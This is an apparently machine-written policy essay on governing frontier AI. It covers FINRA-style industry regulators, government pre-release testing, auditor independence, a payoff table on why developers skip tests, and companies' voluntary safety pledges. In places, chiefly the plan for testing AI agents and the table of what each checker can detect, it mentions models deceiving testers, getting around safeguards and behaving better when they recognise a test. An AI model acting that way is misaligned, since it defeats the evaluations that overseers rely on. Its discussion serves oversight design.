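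Fines are a small part of this. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and may spend the money only on certain purposes that its board approves. Without that restriction, FINRA could balance its budget by fining more firms. At the moment, the more common worry is that FINRA disciplines too few firms. It brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) links the fall to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation. The number of cases alone doesn't show whether FINRA has become more lenient or brokers have become more honest.

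FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage business for years without uncovering his enormous fraud. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business at the same firm, and FINRA said it had no power to examine that business. The SEC did have that power but missed the fraud too. Similarly, an AI body that reviewed only models awaiting release would not see what Company A did with a model it kept for internal use.

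Two features of FINRA would be hard to copy. Its power comes from a law that makes membership compulsory. If a voluntary AI body expelled Company A, the company could keep all its customers. FINRA also has thousands of members, few of which could damage its budget by leaving. If five frontier developers funded an AI body equally and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its income and, being new, would have no investment portfolio to make up the difference.

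### What government testers can do now

The US government already tests some frontier models through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where staff can use secret information about how foreign hackers work.

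A month later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not allow this part to be read as authority for a compulsory licence.

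These 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. This sequence is sensible because a hospital or power company with early access can repair its systems before criminals get a similar model. But the order, unlike CAISI's broader agreements, covers only cyberattacks, so a developer could complete the whole process without anyone asking whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

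The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the order. A major developer can refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order also provides no new money. Agencies that collect details of every leading model would become an attractive target for spies. The same analysis notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require NIST to tell the public about its tests, so outsiders could not judge how good those tests were.

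The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the order's standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from developers. This would only partly fix the problem of one official both setting and applying the threshold. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of the centres, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the officials whose work they were checking. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Without published criteria, a bank that the government turns down cannot tell whether its security was inadequate or officials simply disliked it.

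Government testing also depends on people who may not stay long. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October, Trump chose four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but the group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot order Company A to hand over a model either.

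### From the Evian summit to Hassabis's plan

On 17 June 2026, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had lunch with the heads of several AI companies in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the United States would lead in close cooperation with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments not to "splinter" into different sets of rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

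Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, recommends that governments accept the offer if government and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable, as international banking rules are. It also recommends standards for how AI companies treat competitors, for example whether smaller firms can get computing power. Those are reasonable concerns, but a safety body would probably work more slowly if it also had to settle disputes about market power, which is already the job of competition authorities.

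In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis set out a detailed plan for a body like FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that its board would have an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats.

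Under the plan, the body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. If Company A's new model scored above those thresholds, the model would count as "Frontier-class" and Company A would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would then encourage Company A to publish technical details of its models, vet important staff, protect its systems against intruders and spend enough on safety research.

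Company A would then share the model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was involved. For AI agents, it could also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check that the model's reasoning was in text that people could read.

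The tests would change, perhaps every quarter, as models passed the old ones. Developers would help write the first set. Later the body would write "held-out" tests, whose questions no developer had seen, so that none could train its model to pass them.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model in the US market would have to pass them, whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin. If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

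Starting with voluntary tests is sensible, since nobody should ban a product for failing a test that may not work. The plan's weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory tests. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were effective, and the companies paying for the body would have an obvious interest in delaying that decision. A private organisation also cannot forbid a sale on its own, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. The plan would work better if Congress passed that law at the start and set a date for the tests to become compulsory unless an independent panel found them unfit.

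The plan's "up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so Company A could share its model three days before release and still comply. Even the full 30 days are tight, because the EU Code's 20 business days of testing take 28 calendar days, leaving two days to interpret the results and fix any problems. And since the plan's review is tied to release, Company A could use the model internally for months before the review.

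Amodei prefers a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration in American aviation. In the long run, both proposals would give someone the power to keep an unsafe model off the market. They differ over whether that power belongs to public officials or to a private board that officials supervise.

### A federal body becomes a private one

The administration was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks and timelines for releasing new models before Hassabis published the plan, as Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). Days after its publication, Bloomberg reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Nobody had settled how to fund the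 regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do, according to the Bloomberg story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

The SEC would be an odd supervisor because it protects investors, and in July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. SEC staff know the subject when they review a FINRA rule on how brokers treat customers. But they would have no particular skill in judging whether a cyberattack test was too easy, so they would probably accept whatever the new body proposed.

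The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft did not win enough support among officials. Some of the president's advisers were openly hostile to the general idea. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, had blamed a strong new Chinese model partly on American calls for government approval of models.

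Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies planned to set up the body on their own, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

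Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The reports in September described no power to punish members. By early December, no public report of a launch had appeared, although the three companies had also signed the White House Accord.

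The Standards Authority could therefore do two or three of the four jobs quickly. But it would lack the compulsory membership, serious penalties, and public agency approval of its rules that make FINRA effective. If Company A joined and then launched its model without the filter, the Authority could expel it, but Company A could keep selling the model.

State law might give the Authority's standards some legal force. If Company A's published framework promised to follow them, breaking them would also violate California's S.B. 53. Company A could still remove the promise, but it would have to explain why publicly, and its competitors would notice.

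Working without a government supervisor also creates a legal risk, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. An AI body under close federal supervision might get similar protection if the law creating it said so. A private body run by three of the largest developers would not have that protection, so its lawyers would probably advise against the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis wanted it to be able to organise.

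Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made a similar case in Europe, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). They argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, can keep up with the technology and prevent a "race to the bottom". The argument is stronger in the EU, where the European AI Office can already fine developers, than in the United States, where that oversight is missing.

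### Five design problems

The most useful criticism of the FINRA model comes from three people who would accept a version of it: Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer; Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser; and Kat Duffy, who studies digital policy. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which they published with the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, identifies five problems that the designers of such a body would have to solve.

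The first concern is independence, because companies would be paying the people who judge them. The article compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the investments they were selling. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing the work to a more generous one. FINRA partly addresses this problem by having a majority of public members on its board. But a professor who joins as an outsider may take consulting work in the industry, and the board can gradually drift towards the member companies' views without anybody breaking a rule.

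FINRA has no experience protecting national security secrets, because inspecting a brokerage firm does not produce information that a foreign army would want. A test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to break into military computers, and a body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Intelligence agencies could take over the work to protect it, but the public would then learn very little, while keeping them out might cause the body to miss dangers that only they could recognise.

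Legitimacy is even harder to earn for a body that hopes to write rules for the world. Officials in Brussels or Seoul have little reason to accept the judgement of an organisation that American companies pay for. Americans may not trust it either if it tests for cyberattacks but ignores what worries them more, such as their jobs and privacy. The complaint about jobs and privacy is fair, but testing a model before release would reveal little about its effect on employment, and a body that tried to cover everything would do most of it badly.

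A body that checks compliance would need both access to AI systems and people who can test them well. Developers now decide what outsiders may examine, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so even a fully independent body could check only what they chose to show it. Most of the people who can run a good test also work for the developers.

The last problem is measurement. Even an honest and well-staffed body would have to use tests that become too easy as models improve, or that models recognise as tests. A certificate also describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and the developer may change the model a week later.

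Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose keeping specification writing, shared testing tools and evaluation separate from the start, each with its own structure and funding. The group writing the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", would take no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for testing equipment and software that every evaluator could use, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks.

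This is a better design than a single body paid for by industry, and it need not be expensive. Writing specifications takes skilled people but little computing power, and tests can be cheap to run once they exist. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000. Most of the money would therefore go to salaries for the people who build such tests.

Companies could still influence evaluations indirectly through the shared infrastructure they fund. If industry paid for a network with excellent cyberattack tests and no tests for deception, evaluators would mostly test for cyberattacks, whatever the specifications required. The group that writes the specifications should therefore decide what industry's money builds. The plan also leaves punishing breaches to somebody else, and separating the other functions will achieve little if a company can ignore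 all of them.

### The objection from smaller and open-source developers

Economists say a regulator has been captured when it ends up serving the industry it regulates. Smaller AI companies fear a regulator that serves the largest firms at everyone else's expense. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes a post in which Gomez, who accepts that AI needs rules, wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them."

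Large companies can gain from strict rules because the cost of compliance does not grow in proportion to sales. If an outside review cost $2 million, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 10% at a start-up with $20 million. The three founders of the Standards Authority could also write their own habits into the rules without any bad intention. For example, they could require safeguards that work only when a company runs the model on its own servers, which would make it impossible for developers of open-weight models to comply.

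Hassabis responds that models below the frontier would be exempt, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption deals with most of the worry about cost. A start-up that builds a chatbot for dentists would never have to pay for the review, and a company whose model reached the frontier would usually have spent far more than $2 million training it. The plan also gives open-source developers a voice on the board.

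The exemption does much less to address the problem of who writes the rules. The body would choose the benchmarks that define the frontier, and could bring a fast-growing competitor under the rules by adding a benchmark on which the competitor's model happened to do well. The rules would also start to apply to a smaller company just as it became a serious rival. Exempt companies might lose customers to approved ones, since Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige.

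The rules also pose a problem for open-weight developers. The exemption depends on a model's ability, not its developer's size, so a small laboratory that wanted to publish a frontier model would have to pass the same tests as Google. This could amount to a ban on publishing the weights, and three companies that mainly sell closed models should not make that decision among themselves.

So Gomez is right about the process, even though the exemption would protect most small companies from the rules. The body could answer much of the objection by giving non-members a vote on where the frontier begins, publishing the evidence for each threshold and letting companies appeal to someone outside it. FINRA's members elect some of its board, but the SEC oversees FINRA, and a small brokerage firm can complain to the SEC about a proposed rule before it takes effect. The planned Standards Authority has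 no equivalent overseer to hear such complaints.

### What each kind of checker can detect

Suppose six things are true of Company A's model, and nobody outside the company knows any of them yet.

| What is true | Company A's own staff | An auditor Company A pays | A government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter was off for two days last month | Can see it in the logs | Can see it, if the contract covers the logs | Unlikely to find out |
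| The company ran the test 14 times and reported the best result | Know already | Can find out from complete records of the runs | Can run its own test and notice a different score |
| Engineers have used the model internally since March | Know already | Can find out, if the contract covers internal use | Learns only what the company discloses |
| The model can exploit a flaw that only spy agencies know about | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Can test for it in a classified setting |
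| The model is far better at hacking than its competitors | Can compare only public models and scores | Can tell, if it audits several developers | Can give every model the same test |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Can compare tests with real use | Can do so with access to records of real use | Sees mostly tests |

A company that assesses its own model has the best access to it and the worst incentives. Company A's engineers could discover five of the six facts, at least in part, but the executives who receive their report also decide when to launch. A good internal team is still necessary because nobody else watches the model every day, but its findings cannot be the only evidence outsiders get.

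Government testers, by contrast, don't need Company A's business, and they know things about foreign hackers that the company doesn't. But an agency that tests a model for a few weeks will learn what the model can do and very little about how the company behaves. CAISI could establish that the model solves 30% of the tasks and never learn that the filter had been off. It might also have to keep its most alarming result secret to protect the public from attackers, so customers couldn't act on it.

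An outside auditor would be the best placed of the three to catch a company that breaks its own rules, because it can in principle see both the model and the company's records. Whether it reports what it sees depends partly on who pays it. The White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and an auditor that gives a company a bad report may not be hired the following year.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.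 Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't establish which mattered most. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to recheck the strength of a safety argument.

A similar system for AI would take the choice of auditor away from Company A. Developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign the auditors, and a government tester such as CAISI would repeat a sample of their tests. A shortage of qualified auditors would make this difficult at first, since a firm that had recently advised Company A could not audit it. Who runs the fund matters just as much. If the Standards Authority certified the auditors, assigned them and set their fees, and three developers controlled its board, an auditor would have to worry about displeasing all three developers instead of one client.

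## Who would adopt the rulebook, and whether adopters keep to it

Even the best auditors can check only the companies that the rules apply to. Supporters often call for a universal rulebook, but "universal" can mean three different things.

| Who adopts it | What that would require | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Agreement among perhaps a dozen companies, or laws that bind all of them | Any one of the companies, as long as the rules are voluntary |
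| All major countries | Compatible laws in the United States, China, the EU and other large markets | The United States or China |
| Everyone who builds or deploys AI | Laws almost everywhere, and some way to check millions of firms | Nobody has a veto, but anyone with a downloaded model can ignore the rules |

Getting every frontier developer to adopt the rulebook would do the most to reduce the risk from the hacking ability that AISI measured, because few companies can build models with that ability. But if nine developers filter out requests for attack code and a tenth does not, criminals will use the tenth's model.

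If all major countries adopted the rulebook, they could bind a company that refused to sign. Each country could put the same text into its own law, as drug regulators do with ICH guidelines, so they wouldn't need a single world law. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and if either country stayed out, many of those developers would stay out too.

Rules that applied to everyone would have to be much less demanding. A dentist who uses a chatbot to write appointment reminders cannot run a 20-day cyberattack test, but could report a serious incident. Some people would break these rules, as some drivers break speed limits, but the rules would still apply to them.

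### Why a developer might skip the tests

Suppose Company A and Company B are about to release equally capable models, and each must decide whether to run the rulebook's tests first. Testing takes time and may reveal a problem that takes weeks to fix. The payoffs below are invented. Company A's comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| | Company B tests | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
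| Company A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Company B tests, Company A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If Company B skips, Company A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Company A therefore does better by skipping whatever Company B does, and the same is true for Company B. Both skip and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

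Now suppose a government keeps untested models out of its market, so a company that skips testing loses 2 points. If Company B tests, Company A gets 3 by testing and only 2 by skipping. If Company B skips, Company A gets 1 by testing and 0 by skipping. Company A does better by testing in either case, and the same is true for Company B, so both companies now test.

This works only if inspectors catch more than half of the skipped tests. The expected penalty is 2 points multiplied by the chance of detection, and it has to exceed the 1 point that a company gains by skipping.

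The penalty also has no effect on a developer outside the market. If Company B sells only elsewhere, it still gains by skipping the tests. Company A still tests, because it gets 1 by testing and 0 by skipping, while Company B gets 4. With no rule, Company A would have got 2, so it has good reason to lobby against a rule that applies only in its own market.

Developers face this choice with every new model, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company tests for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips. A company that skips gains 1 point on that release and loses 1 point on every later one. If it values each release at least half as much as the one before, it gains nothing overall by skipping. This only works if each company can see whether the other tested. It also fails if one early release could give a company a permanent lead, for example by automating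 its research.

The numbers don't include reputation or the fear of causing a disaster, both of which can make a company wait. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 although no rule required it to. Still, the example shows how a developer can sincerely support a rule for everyone and refuse to be the only one following it.

### Which companies have signed up

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR.

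Publishing a policy is not very demanding. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them.

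The EU Code has more signatories, but several of them, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from the frontier of AI development. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories. A later European Commission list has 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter and criticized the others for "overreach". No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed examined it.

Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The Code is more detailed than the Act by design, and Meta still has to obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe. The European AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Europe therefore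 already has a version of the market penalty in the example, though nobody yet knows how often the AI Office will detect a breach.

### Statements by governments

In September 2026 Norway and Finland led a joint statement on frontier AI. Its first version, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries a day later, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports 22 by early October.

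The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a threshold.

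Signing was easy for these governments because the statement contains no promise to pass a law, and few of them are home to a frontier developer. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories on 22 September. The signatories are still important as customers, especially those in the EU, which can keep a model out of a very large market.

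Company leaders asked for something similar at a UN Security Council meeting the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK joined five governments that had already signed the September statement. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. According to the declaration, developers will build ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed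 to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

The standard format would make it much easier to compare results like those of Company A and Company B. But the declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

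### China and the United States

China already requires some checks before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public-facing generative models that could influence public opinion and put them through a security assessment (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The assessments cover issues such as discrimination and "core socialist values", but mostly do not address catastrophic risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework does cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding.

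Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also made a voluntary pledge in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not publish the results.

China can therefore compel a company to take a test, but its compulsory tests mostly don't cover the dangers that matter for a frontier rulebook. The United States has better tests of dangerous abilities but no general power to require them. The US government has also opposed international regulation because it fears that rules would slow innovation. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement anyway, Uuk reports. In late November, officials in Brussels were hoping for a deal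 after the US midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A more hopeful commentary, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), argues that governments are coming to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

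That shared list is a good place to start, but agreeing on a danger is much easier than letting a rival's inspectors examine a model. A test that shows how well a model can break into networks is also valuable to any government that employs hackers. Common definitions and incident reports are more realistic first steps than shared cyberattack tests because they reveal less.

China is also building its own international organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The world could end up with two rulebooks, each backed by many countries.

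### How well prepared countries are

Even a willing government needs people and procedures to apply a rulebook. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China, India and the UK. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers at Chinese institutions did most of the writing, although one of the three co-leads is at Cambridge.

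The researchers used public information available by 31 August 2026 to answer 130 questions about each country, such as whether its law covers reports of near misses. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The two highest grades mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
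|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Sharing risk information across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how companies deploy models | About a fifth |

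Governments are much better at writing rules than at checking whether anyone follows them. Only about six of the 24 governments graded have a settled way to receive incident reports, so most would lack one if they all adopted the same rulebook now. High-income countries had the best grades overall. Middle- and low-income countries had much lower grades, which were similar for the two groups.

The grades measure published arrangements, not how well they work, so they may be too low for a government that tests models in secret and too high for one with a law that nobody enforces. Only three of the countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are lower-middle- or low-income, so the results are weak evidence about poor countries in general. The researchers also chose countries partly because public information about them was available, which probably makes the world look better prepared than it is.

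### Promises to the White House

The best-studied set of voluntary AI promises dates from 2023, when 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, agreed on 363, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

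The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores fit 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements, and the other two companies that scored above zero can have met only one each, which makes a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

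A zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so a score of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. The companies had mostly not agreed to publish such evidence, and a careful company may say little about security. Some other scores overstate how well the companies did. They averaged 92% on watermarking and related ways to label AI-generated images and audio, partly because half of them made no models that generate images or audio and passed automatically.

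The results are therefore better evidence about the design of the commitments than about the honesty of the companies. The companies did not have to report their progress, and phrases such as "advancing privacy" set no clear standard for success. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did for each commitment, for example after six months. The White House Accord of 2026 repeats part of the earlier mistake because it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

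### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent behaviour. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each one. The institute averaged their grades.

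| Company | Score on White House promises, 2024 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 | EU Code | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | Signed (Google) | No |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | No | No |
| Z.ai | Made no promises | D− | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Made no promises | D− | No | No |
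| xAI | Made no promises | F | Safety chapter only | No |
| DeepSeek | Made no promises | F | No | No |
| Mistral | Made no promises | F | Signed | Signed |

The reviewers used their own standards of good practice to judge companies, so an F doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Reviewers who worry most about extinction will also grade more harshly than others. The two studies rank the same four American companies in almost the same order, but companies that publish a lot score better in both, so a secretive company could be safer than it looks.

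Mistral shows why counting signatures can mislead. It came last in the index despite having signed the EU Code, and it later signed the Paris Declaration. It may not have broken the Code, whose safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. But Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had both promised in Seoul to publish a safety policy, and two years later the Future of Life Institute was still telling both to publish a full one. That is a clearer failure than a low grade, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

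The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In 2024 the company restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

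Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still makes a few promises to delay, which depend on what its competitors do.

Its main reason is that less careful companies keep going if one developer stops alone. This is a "collective action problem" like the one in the payoff table. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

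Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post about the change. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models. RAND, for example, considers its own highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

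The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Defenders can say that the company always described the policy as subject to revision, announced the change openly and made it before the old version forced a pause. But that timing also counts against the pledge, because a legislator who put off a law in response to a company's promise has no remedy if the company can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic published three more revisions in the following three months and has since published a fourth.

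The policy did lead Anthropic to develop filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, which the company switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic could adopt these safeguards without help from its competitors. Its experience suggests that voluntary rules work when they are fairly easy to follow and become unreliable when a company expects to fall behind by following them.

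Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to prove their systems safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic has just weakened its own promise, so it has an obvious interest in saying that everyone is responsible for the solution, but the payoff example supports its argument.

### How banking and money-laundering rules spread

Brookings argues that a standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion", and offers two international bodies as stronger models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Neither can pass a law, yet most of the world follows their standards to some degree.

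The central bank governors of a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a West German bank, caused losses abroad. The commentary wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis, which instead led to Basel III, a new set of rules. This history matters for AI because the committee took 14 years to agree its first rules on bank capital but only about two years to respond to the crisis. Governments that want a quick response to an AI disaster should set up the organisation beforehand.

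The first Basel capital rules, agreed in 1988, required banks to have at least €8 of their own capital for every €100 they lent to an ordinary company. Stricter rules make lending less profitable, so no country wanted to adopt them alone. In 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on rules together. Foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London then had to consider that the rules might apply to them too. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee soon joined, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version.

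Access to two markets was therefore much of the reason countries adopted the Basel rules, as in the payoff example. But national regulators still have to turn the rules into law, and they can delay. The last major part of Basel III was due in January 2023, and the United States, the EU and the UK all missed the date.

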